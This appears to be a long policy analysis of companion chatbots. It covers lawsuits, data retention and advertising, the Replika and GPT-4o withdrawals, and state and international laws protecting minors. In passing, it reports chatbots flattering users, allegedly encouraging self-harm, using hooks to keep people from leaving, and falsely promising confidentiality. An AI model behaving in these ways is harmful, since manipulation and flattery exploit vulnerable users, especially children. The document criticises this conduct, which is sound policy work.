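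Causation may be the hardest thing for the families to prove. Suicide usually has several causes, and people often turn to chatbots because they are already distressed. Evidence that a model gives bad replies doesn't establish how a reply affected a particular person. The families must show that the chatbot was a cause of the death, though not the only one.

Companies also argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. A woman suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If a detector had flagged such a plan, the company would find it much harder to claim it could not have known, although it would not automatically have a legal duty to warn. This gives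 companies a reason to detect less, unless the law requires detection.

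## Handling confidences, updates and shutdowns

Conversations that reveal danger also contain things people have told nobody else. By now the girl who missed the concert has told her chatbot about five months of quarrels, moods and fears. The developer has to decide how long to keep these conversations, what to use them for and who may read them. It also has to decide what happens to her chatbot when it replaces the model or closes the service. Either change can hurt users even if their conversations stay private.

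### What users give away

For *Me, myself and AI*, Muldoon and Mullally (2025) surveyed 1,160 people aged 18 to 24 in the UK. Two in five had asked an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, but only 31% said they had ever shared personal details with one. Some must therefore have sought this help without thinking they had shared anything personal. They may have counted only details such as names and addresses, but the story of a family quarrel can identify someone just as well.

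A developer can also infer things nobody told it. If the girl writes after midnight on school nights, it can guess her age and that she sleeps badly. It can learn which moods keep her talking longest. The record also includes her two friends, who never agreed to any terms of service.

| Choice | What it offers | What it risks | A defensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the conversations | Continuity, and evidence if something goes wrong | A leak exposes years of confidences | A stated period for each purpose; deleting a chat also deletes the notes made from it |
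| Train on them | Better replies | The model repeats private details | Only if an adult user opts in |
| Use them for advertising | Income that pays for free access | The company profits from knowing when she is low | Never use confidences to choose or time an advertisement |
| Show them to parents | Help for a child in danger | She stops confiding | Alerts about serious danger, without transcripts |
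| Give them to courts | Evidence for someone who has suffered harm | Strangers read them in a lawsuit | Hand over only what a valid order requires, and tell the user if the law allows |

Some of these aims conflict. Outsiders need crisis records to check how a developer handled an emergency, while privacy favours early deletion. A developer can keep the record of an alert and its own response for longer than the conversation around it. (The next section covers statutory limits on what a companion may remember about a minor.)

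No developer can promise to keep a conversation from the courts. A judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers her former boyfriend's chat logs, and that order may have helped to protect her. So when a chatbot tells the girl "this stays between us", it may sound kind, but the claim is false.

### Training and retention at Replika

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante privacy, ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) later found that, as of that month in 2023, Luka was breaching EU law in three ways. It had not identified a legal basis for each use of personal data, including model training. Its privacy policy was available only in English and didn't say how long data would be kept. It also had no age check, although it said the service was for adults.

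Luka told the Garante that it trained its model on users' reactions to replies, such as "love" or "offensive", and on snippets of the surrounding chat. It said this involved no personal data because it removed names and contact details and shuffled the snippets. But even without names, a classmate could recognise the story of two friends, a concert and a girl left at home. Luka also argued that users who volunteer sensitive information explicitly consent to its processing. This seems wrong, since someone who tells Replika about an illness has agreed to talk about it, but not to every later use of what she said.

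Luka said it kept data for as long as it reasonably needed to give users a "safe, enjoyable and successful experience". This hardly limits retention, because a longer memory nearly always makes conversation smoother. By February 2024 Luka had corrected its account of the legal bases for processing data, but the policy still gave no retention period.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million and opened a separate inquiry into how it trained the model, according to its press release *AI* (2025). An appeal was pending when the Garante announced the fine. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the Garante's order against OpenAI because of a dispute over jurisdiction, without examining the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Luka had also disputed jurisdiction, claiming an establishment in the Netherlands, but the Garante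 found no evidence of one.

Regulators can change a product even if their fines are later overturned. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that within weeks of the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI let users opt out of having their data used for training and introduced an age check.

### Advertising in and from conversations

Luka told the Garante that it did not use conversations for advertising. Other companies appear to have been less careful. Muldoon and Mullally cite a 2024 Mozilla Foundation review that reported that more than 90% of 11 companion apps sold users' data. Such reviews rely largely on privacy policies, which are better evidence of what companies allow themselves to do than of what they actually do.

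OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). When it announced the ads that January, OpenAI said that advertisers would not see conversations and that ads would not influence answers. It also said that ads would not appear to users it believed to be minors, or near sensitive subjects such as mental health. In October 2025, Meta had announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see on its platforms, except for conversations about subjects such as health and religion.

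A developer that doesn't share chats with advertisers can still use them to choose which advertisements to show. A list of sensitive subjects also misses much of what people confide. A girl who writes "I have nobody to sit with at lunch" hasn't disclosed medical information, but she has told the company a good deal about what she might buy. If a companion carries advertising at all, the developer should choose it without using the conversation. The companion should never make paid recommendations in its own voice, because she would take them as a friend's advice.

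### Replika's change of February 2023

The Garante's order applied only to Italy and mainly concerned minors. Luka blocked Italian users, but it also removed erotic role-play without warning for paying subscribers everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject", users wrote of rejection and heartbreak, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before 1 February restore the earlier version.

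The researchers compared 3,072 posts on Replika forums before the change with 9,721 in the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Because posting increased overall, the proportions are more informative than the counts. Among posts that were either positive or negative, the negative share rose from about half to 70%. No similar shift occurred at the same time of year in 2022, or around another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal was very probably the cause.

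*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a more dramatic figure, a fivefold rise in posts about mental health, from 0.13% to 0.65%. If these are shares of the same posts, they amount to about four posts before the change and 63 after it. The increase is worrying, but four posts are too few for a reliable baseline.

De Freitas and colleagues think users grieved because they felt the original companion was gone. They cite research in which changes to personality or moral character mattered more than lost memories when people judged whether someone was still the same person. If this is also true of companions, a developer that keeps every stored note but changes how the companion replies has not preserved what users cared about most.

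### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. One user, quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), called the model their "best AI friend" and wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye."

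On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that newer models had adjustable warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But that is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and they were probably unusually attached to the model, because they had gone out of their way to keep using it after it stopped being the default in August.

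For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, and campaigners aren't typical users. But many of them objected to how OpenAI made the decision to withdraw the model, as well as to what they had lost.

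Some users built their own versions of GPT-4o before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI kept the model available to outside programmers, but Wu notes that on 17 February it withdrew the version that was updated to match ChatGPT's and left an older one from November 2024. People who moved to the newer models soon had to adjust again. OpenAI had cited improvements in GPT-5.1, among other models, to justify the change, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1 as retired on 11 March.

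### What makes a disruption worse

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 changes that companies made to 19 AI companion platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven removed a companion, model or whole service. The others changed the model, removed a feature, or limited the amount, topics or channels of conversation. Companies acted for safety or legal reasons in 15 cases, for commercial reasons in 11 and as part of product development in five, with one case counted twice.

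The researchers rated each event on four risk factors that a developer can assess beforehand. They then analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from around the time of 19 of the events, using programs that detect language associated with distress. They compared the 14 days after each event with the trend over the previous 90 days, adjusting for shifts in three unrelated forums.

| Risk factor | Events rated high | Immediate response, compared with events rated low |
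|---|---|---|
| *Relational discontinuity*: users lose something that sustained the relationship | 22 of 30 | Odds of suicidal language 46% higher; loneliness 35% higher |
| *Population vulnerability*: the change directly affects children or people with health problems | 9 of 30 | No difference detected |
| *Communication deficit*: the company gives no adequate explanation beforehand | 20 of 30 | No difference detected |
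| *Transition-support deficit*: users get no export, continued access or other practical help | 22 of 30 | Odds of loneliness 49% higher; depression 8% higher |

After an average event, the odds of anxious language rose by 10% (95% interval 0.3% to 21%) and of stressed language by 6% (0.2% to 12%). The odds of suicidal language rose by 11.5%, but the interval runs from −1% to 25%, so the data are compatible with no average effect. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal language before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would raise that share to about 2.2%.

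The comparisons between events are less certain, because they rely on only 19 events to separate four factors. The 46% figure has an interval from 10% to 91%, and the 49% figure for loneliness has an interval from 7% to 108%. The sample also favours changes that caused an outcry, and language on a forum is not a diagnosis. Oddly, grief language was more positive after changes that broke the relationship than after those that didn't.

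The study therefore supports providing practical help, but it doesn't show that warnings are useless. Depressive language rose faster over the following days when companies had explained too little, though that estimate is also uncertain. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people that an AI interaction would end reduced their sense of loss, especially among those who were more attached.

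### A procedure for material changes

A change is material if it removes or restricts something users rely on to recognise or reach their companion, however little code it involves. Faults can matter too. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, studied Replika forum comments from 2017 to 2020 and found that bugs hurt users emotionally and made them feel less close to the chatbot.

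The table sets out five steps for a planned change and compares them with OpenAI's notice of GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026.

| Step | What the developer should do | What OpenAI's notice provided |
|---|---|---|
| Assess attachment | Find out how many people rely on the companion for support, and for how long they have done so | The share of users choosing the model each day |
| Give notice and reasons | Tell users in the app what will change, when and why | 15 days' notice; most people had moved to better models |
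| Allow export of memories | Supply the chats, stored notes and persona description in a readable file | No mention of export |
| Offer a transition | Let the old and new versions overlap, and help people who are distressed | A "Friendly" style and controls for warmth on models already available |
| Review afterwards | Measure distress and complaints at set dates, and publish the results | No date or measure for a review |

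The notice was a clear improvement on August, when the model disappeared without warning. Its weakest point was the assessment, because daily use measures a model's popularity, not how much its remaining users depend on it. OpenAI could have asked those users in a voluntary survey, without searching intimate conversations for signs of who would grieve.

The reasons OpenAI gave for retiring GPT-4o may also have been incomplete. Wu notes that OpenAI had elsewhere credited GPT-5 with reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. If that was part of why OpenAI retired the older model, the duty of candour required it to tell users.

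Fifteen days also seems short for people who had used the model for a year or more. Two months would be a reasonable minimum for a planned retirement, though no study has established the right period. The company should announce the retirement itself rather than have the companion act as if it were dying. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its eulogy, which encouraged the feelings the company wanted to discourage.

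Closing a whole service is harder, because a company that has run out of money can't pay for a transition. Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, shut down after a funding round collapsed, but released OpenMoxie so that owners could keep the robot's basic functions. Soulmate gave its users a week's notice and no practical help. Developers should plan for a shutdown and set aside money for it while they can still afford to. They should also promise in advance that no buyer will receive users' conversations without their consent, because a company that has already failed may have little control over what is sold.

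### When a harmful feature has to go at once

A developer can't wait two months to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. OpenAI was right to take only days to reverse the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users. In an emergency, the developer has to explain the change while making it or just afterwards, but can still leave harmless parts of the companion alone, offer support and review what happened.

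Luka had grounds to act quickly, since it had no way to tell adults from minors. It could have suspended erotic role-play until it had an age check, and told users that the company had made this decision and why. Instead, the companion refused without explanation, so people took the refusal as rejection by a partner.

Safety measures can also interrupt people at a bad moment. In September 2025 OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen a different one. The new model may have been better at handling danger, but a distressed user could find the chatbot's manner changing just as she opened up. The chatbot should tell her about the switch and continue from what she has just said.

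Developers have more time to phase out a feature if its harm builds up slowly. Shrinking time limits like those Character.AI set for minors are a defensible way to end a habit, but sexual conversation with a child should stop the same day.

### Whether preserving a companion entrenches dependence

Measures that soften a change for users may also prolong a harmful attachment. If GPT-4o did encourage unhealthy reliance, keeping it available to its most devoted users would have prolonged its use by the people it was harming most.

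But removing a companion doesn't reliably end the attachment. When Soulmate closed, many of the 58 users Banks studied tried to recreate their companion on another platform, as some of GPT-4o's users later did. The new version may have weaker safeguards and no one watching for signs of danger. The volunteers who gave up AI in a study by Zhao and colleagues became slightly less lonely, but few of them had used it as a confidant. It is unclear whether a gradual ending leaves attached users less dependent than an abrupt one, since Do and colleagues followed the forums for only 14 days.

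How long users keep access to an old companion model should depend on why the developer is retiring it. A developer that retires a harmless model to save money has little excuse for refusing longer access to users who will pay for it. If the model seems to make people dependent, the transition should be short and have a fixed end date. Users should get their history in either case, because it is theirs, but the developer needn't help them revive the character elsewhere.

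A good ending for the girl might take a few weeks. The developer would tell her when and why the chatbot will shut down, and the chatbot would help her choose which conversations to save. It could also ask who she would like to talk to afterwards, and offer to help her write to them.

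## Writing laws for companion chatbots

Most of the duties that ethicists propose for developers are voluntary, but legislators have begun to change that. In 2026 they introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 34 US states, and 16 had become law by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. Each legislature had to decide which chatbots to cover, what to require, how companies should identify children, and who would enforce the rules.

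### Which chatbots to cover

A law can define a companion by how its developer markets it, by what it can do, or by how people use it. Marketing is the easiest test to apply, but JCOTS concludes that a separate category for products sold as companions makes no sense for policy. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support turned to a chatbot marketed for companionship.

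Other evidence in the same report suggests that the distinction between companion apps and general chatbots still matters. In a test of 25 chatbots with simulated teenage health emergencies, general chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion apps only 22% of the time. Marketing is therefore a poor way to decide which chatbots a law covers, but regulators have good reason to inspect the apps marketed as companions first.

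California's law defines a companion by its capabilities, as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's analysis, says this is likely to include some general chatbots, because a system that remembers its users can qualify even if nobody designed it for companionship. A company can apply this test before launch.

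The drawback is that almost any good chatbot can meet somebody's social needs, so the exemptions largely determine which chatbots the law covers. California exempts customer service bots, certain video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, although a lonely child can also confide in a smart speaker. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support for the state's first companion law after industry won such exemptions.

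New York's definition is wider still, covering any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation. A research or technical assistant is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics, so an ordinary homework chatbot is covered. Colorado covers AI services open to the public that primarily simulate human conversation, although a Senate committee exempted some features inside other software if they don't encourage emotional dependence (Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*).

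Before launch, a company can't apply a definition based on how people use its chatbot. But a legislature could first cover chatbots based on what they can do, then add duties once a developer's own data show that many people rely on its product for comfort. JCOTS suggests the related approach of exempting chatbots that can't sustain a relationship, for example because they keep no memory between conversations. This would give developers a reason to leave memory out of products that don't need it.

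### What California requires

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that the chatbot is AI. The company must also have and publish a protocol for suicide and self-harm. When it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit content from these users. Several other states copied this model.

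The governor signed a much more detailed successor, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company can either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. A company that excludes children must check ages and publicly explain how it does so, but is exempt from most of the other duties.

A company that admits children must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, invasions of privacy, unlawful discrimination, and severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child". That last phrase could be a weakness because, if companions harm mainly a vulnerable minority, a company might argue that a reasonable child would not have been harmed.

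The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change:

- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into the next.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use is at most two hours a day.

These settings stay in place if no parent links an account, so they also protect teenagers whose parents aren't involved. This is hard on a 17-year-old who can't ask her parents, although the law lets users aged 16 and over reopen a stored conversation if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. No trial has shown that one hour or two hours is the right limit.

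SB 1119 then requires a company to take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from doing 14 things with a child. They include claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and praising the child out of proportion to the context. Most of these match the experimental evidence on flattery and attachment reasonably well. The ban on encouraging emotional reliance still allows the chatbot to comfort a child who is upset.

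If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It may therefore choose the crisis line and tell no parent, even when a parent could have stayed with the child. It must not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. Once the company knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable.

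SB 1119 seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for children. It deletes the older law's rules for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. Until then, as the text reads, neither law will require break reminders for children or measures against sexually explicit chat. The suicide protocol, which protects users of all ages, stays in force.

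### What New York and Colorado require

New York already had a law requiring AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to help and interrupt extended use. It has been in force since November 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. On 28 October 2026 the governor signed a further act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. As passed, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) prohibits twelve types of feature, which fall into three groups:

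- *Simulated companionship.* The chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or has emotions, or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user. It may not offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter the user, or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.
- *Memory and deception.* It may not use personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. It may not deceive minors about being a machine.
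- *Direct danger.* It may not promote self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encourage secrecy or isolation, put engagement before its safety guardrails, or produce sexually explicit content.

California requires reasonable measures, while New York makes it unlawful to provide a feature that does any of these things "at any point" in an interaction. New York's standard is hard to meet for a system that picks its words by probability. Even the best model in the CoMPASS tests occasionally returned a simulated user's affection.

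Colorado's governor signed an act on conversational AI services on 29 May 2026. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), companies must estimate users' ages, disclose that the service is AI, and have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. For known minors, they may not offer points or rewards for engagement, and must take "technically feasible" measures against sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. These duties begin on 1 January 2027 and annual reporting on 1 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

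All three states rely heavily on telling users that they are talking to AI. This is easy to do and rarely does harm, but when Cheng and colleagues tested a label, it did not significantly change the effect of flattery. The limits on flattery and on claims of emotion probably matter more.

None of the three laws appears to require notice before a company changes or withdraws a companion. California's comes closest, because a substantial modification triggers a risk assessment, but the assessment covers whether the new version is dangerous to children, not what users will lose. The laws also give adults little beyond disclosure and a crisis protocol, so an adult whose companion begs them not to log off gets almost no protection. JCOTS notes that several states focused on minors partly because a presidential order against burdensome state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

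### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for companions. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines for breaching these prohibitions can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

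Unlike most of the American rules, the prohibition on manipulation protects adults, but its threshold of significant harm is high. A farewell hook that keeps someone talking for an extra minute and a half would probably not meet it, even if the company designed the hook to override their decision to leave. A regulator would have a better case if it could show that the same technique had made a teenager lose months of sleep and schoolwork.

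China's internet regulator proposed more intrusive rules in draft measures published for comment on 27 December 2025. The draft covered services that simulate human personality and engage people emotionally. It would require companies to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to pause after two hours, and make it easy to leave. If a user raised suicide, a human operator would take over the conversation. Companies would need a user's separate consent before training on that user's conversations.

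Some of the draft is close to what the evidence supports, especially the rule about leaving. The requirement to hand over to a person goes further than California's crisis protocol, which a company can satisfy with software and a telephone number. But a company can't monitor all users for dependence without reading many private conversations. The draft also restricted content on grounds of national interest and required training data to reflect "core socialist values". A safety rule that gives companies a reason to study users' emotions is riskier when the state also controls what chatbots may say.

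Australia regulates AI companions through industry codes under its online safety law. Since March 2026, the codes have required companies to keep children away from sexual conversations and material that encourages self-harm. The codes focus on harmful content, so a chatbot can be clingy or flattering and still comply.

| Law | Which chatbots | Main requirements | Age checks | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
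| California, SB 243 | Can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Disclosure; suicide protocol; a few rules for known minors | None | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 1119 | The same | Risk assessment; protective defaults; 14 behaviours to prevent; crisis duties; audits | Determine age, or treat everyone as a child | January 2027; most duties from July 2027 |
| New York, S9051B | Any generative AI that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation | None of 12 types of feature for minors | Needed before offering those features to anyone | January 2027 |
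| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | Public services that mainly simulate conversation | Disclosure; suicide protocol; no engagement rewards or simulated dependence for minors | Estimate age | January 2027; reports from July 2027 |
| EU AI Act | AI systems generally | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm; disclosure | None | February 2025; disclosure from August 2026 |
| China, draft measures | Simulate a personality and engage emotionally | Monitoring for dependence; human takeover in a crisis; easy exit | Recognise likely minors and switch to a minors' mode | Published for comment in December 2025 |
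| Australia, industry codes | Companion chatbots among other services | Keep sexual and self-harm material from children | For services that can produce such material | March 2026 |

### A general chatbot that admits 15-year-olds

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot with memory and accepts users aged 15 and over. It doesn't market the chatbot as a friend. In August 2027 a 15-year-old boy signs up for help with algebra, and one evening he writes that his girlfriend has left him and he hasn't slept since.

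Both states' laws probably cover the product. It meets California's definition because it has memory and gives human-like replies. New York's law requires only that it hold an ongoing conversation, and its use for algebra doesn't exempt it because it will also talk about girlfriends.

In California, the company's app requests an age signal from the phone, which places the user in a range such as 13 to 15. For users on a web browser, the company needs another reasonable way to determine that they are not minors. Eichen and Leong say that California's proposed regulations would accept facial estimation or a document, but not a user's own statement. The two routes are inconsistent, since the phone's signal may rest on whatever birthday someone typed in when setting it up.

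New York would require companies to offer more than one method of checking age. At least one method would have to work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. Companies would have to delete the information immediately after the check unless another law required them to keep it. They could accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claimed to be a minor.

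On Monday, the chatbot could reply, "That sounds painful, and two nights without sleep would make anything feel worse," which should be lawful in both states. "I'm heartbroken for you" breaches New York's rule on emotions, and California requires the company to prevent such statements. "You deserve so much better than her" is riskier in New York, which prohibits any flattery, than in California, which restricts only excessive praise. "You can always come to me when you feel like this" encourages him to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, which the company must try to prevent in California.

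On Wednesday the boy comes back with another equation. The chatbot could open with "Did you manage to sleep?" only if it remembered personal details from their earlier conversation. In California this kind of memory is off by default, but his mother could link her account and turn it on. In New York she can't, because the act has no exception for parental consent. The chatbot can remember which equations he finds hard, since that is hardly personal, but not that he was miserable on Monday.

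California's default limits end a boy's chatbot session after an hour and cap his daily use at two hours, whether he is doing algebra or talking about a break-up. New York sets no time limit. A limit meant to prevent emotional dependence seems badly aimed if it also stops him from finishing his homework. A legislature could exempt schoolwork, but the company would then have to classify his conversations by topic.

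Suppose that two weeks later he writes that nobody would notice if he disappeared. In both New York and California, the chatbot may ask what he means, since this responds directly to what he wrote. But the remark is more worrying after two weeks of sleeplessness and hopelessness, and New York prohibits features that use personal or health information from earlier sessions, with no express exception for safety. California has such an exception, because its definition of persistent memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe.

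New York's attorney general could and should address this by regulation. Companies may be able to read the rule as covering only what the chatbot says, which would still let a separate safety detector review earlier conversations. But their lawyers might not want to rely on that reading when the penalty is $25,000 per violation.

The company could satisfy both states with one version that follows the stricter rule wherever their laws differ. The boy would get a kind chatbot that retains little, doesn't flatter him and sends him no notifications. A cautious reading of the evidence supports a similar design, except that the safety system should retain more than the chatbot does.

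### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Colorado relies mainly on companies' annual reports, while California adds independent audits. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for a chatbot released after that date, and then every two years. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*.

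The auditor has to report whether the company set up and followed policies to comply with the law, and describe how it tested its safeguards. A company could pass the audit with a chatbot that makes some children lonelier, because nobody has to run a trial to test for that effect. But an auditor can catch a company that promised a crisis protocol and never staffed it.

Two years is also a long time for this technology. SB 1119 requires an extra audit before a substantial modification only if the company's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. OpenAI's evaluations looked good before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users. A similar assessment under SB 1119 would have shown no increased risk, so no auditor would have seen the update before users did.

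The full audit report stays confidential. The company sends a summary to the attorney general, who may request the full report for cause. It also publishes a high-level summary. This protects trade secrets but keeps most of the detail from outside researchers. JCOTS argues that this kind of secrecy delayed action on social media for years, and proposes that companies file risk assessments and incident reports with a state agency. Publishing results such as how often a chatbot fails in a simulated crisis would reveal few trade secrets.

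The states also set different penalties. California's public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. New York's maximum is $25,000 per violation. Colorado's penalty is $1,000 per violation with no overall cap, according to Healthier Colorado (2026), a group that campaigned for the law. If a company broke one rule for 10,000 children and the courts counted one violation per child, the maximum would be $10 million in Colorado, $250 million in New York, and, in California, $50 million for negligent violations or $150 million for intentional ones.

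*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully collected data and of any AI model trained on it. Such an order could cost a large developer far more than the fines. It is also a blunt remedy, because destroying the model would take away every user's companion at once.

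In California, a child who suffers actual harm can also sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. A claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress. New York's act leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Private suits matter because, as JCOTS points out, attorneys general are often short of staff and money. But these suits favour families who can find a lawyer and prove an injury, which the 16-year-old who lost touch with her friends probably couldn't do.

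### Objections to the laws

The most immediate problem is vagueness, and New York's law is the vaguest. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a boy asks which of two essay openings is better, the answer might count as a personal opinion. A chatbot that plays a waiter to help him practise Spanish is pretending to be human, and one that calls itself his tutor may be claiming a professional relationship.

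The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of the bill, argued that such rules would in effect bar minors from essential tools. It also objected that the bill required age checks while defining a minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. These two provisions are more compatible in the enacted text than this objection suggests. A company may offer the prohibited features only to someone it doesn't know to be a minor and whose age it has checked by an approved method. A company that unknowingly offers them to a 15-year-old is therefore protected only if it has done that check.

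Supporters can reply that a precise list is easy to evade. If a law banned only the words "I love you", developers would find others. Supporters can also reply that the attorney general, whose office helped write the bill according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), can clarify it by regulation. This second reply is weaker because the law takes effect nine weeks after the governor signed it. The regulations could include worked examples and borrow measures from research on flattery, such as how often a chatbot sides with a user whom most people would judge to be in the wrong.

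The same objection applies to Colorado, though less strongly, because "technically feasible" can be read in many ways. The state's attorney general proposed rules on 11 August 2026 and invited comments (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2026).

*Free speech* is the objection most likely to reach the US Supreme Court. The settlement in *Garcia* left open whether a chatbot's output counts as speech and whether users have a right to receive it, and JCOTS notes that both questions matter for these laws too. Defenders of the laws usually reply by distinguishing product design from ideas, as the judge in *Garcia* did. That distinction works well for rules on notifications, stored memories and rewards for daily use. It also works fairly well for a ban on chatbots falsely claiming to be human, since a company has little legitimate interest in deceiving a child.

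New York's ban on personal opinions looks hard to defend on free-speech grounds. It singles out a kind of expression, applies even when the user asks for an opinion, and covers opinions on novels as well as on the user's friends. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it let Texas require age checks for sexual material. Judging by these rulings, the rules on sexual content look most likely to survive a court challenge, and the ban on opinions least likely. Both SB 1119 and the New York act say that if a court strikes out one part, the rest of the act survives.

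*Privacy* is a reason against any law that requires a company to check every user's age to protect some of them. California lets companies avoid the check by giving everyone the protections for children. But few companies will want to limit every adult to two hours a day, so most will probably check ages. New York's rules on deletion and anonymity protect privacy better than California's bare requirement to check ages.

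California also requires companies to keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years after a crisis notice. They may not delete the child's account during that time. The record may be the only evidence a family has if the chatbot gave dangerous advice, but a child who recovers and wants the conversation erased will have to wait. A fair compromise would restrict the record to safety reviews and legal claims.

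Small firms may struggle to pay for assessments and auditors, and heavy fixed costs would leave the market to the largest developers. California exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032, but not from the other duties. A bill in Virginia would have covered only companies with at least 500,000 monthly users.

But California's threshold is much too high. Few specialist companion companies are likely to earn that much, so the exemption will cover most of the apps that did worst in the test with simulated emergencies, while OpenAI and Google pay for audits. A threshold based on how many children use a product would be better, with a shorter, cheaper audit for small companies.

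### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress had passed no law on chatbots by August 2026, according to JCOTS, and in late October LaCasse still described the states as acting in place of the federal government. The KIDS Act, the bill that had got furthest, had passed the House and would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. The GUARD Act, which had only been introduced, would bar minors from AI companions and require age verification.

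A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Which of these a bill sets could matter more than anything else in it. The SAFE BOTs Act, for example, would require disclosures, a crisis policy and a reminder to take a break after three hours, and would stop states from legislating on the same matters. If it passed in that form, California could lose some of its stricter rules and be left with protections close to those it had already replaced as inadequate.

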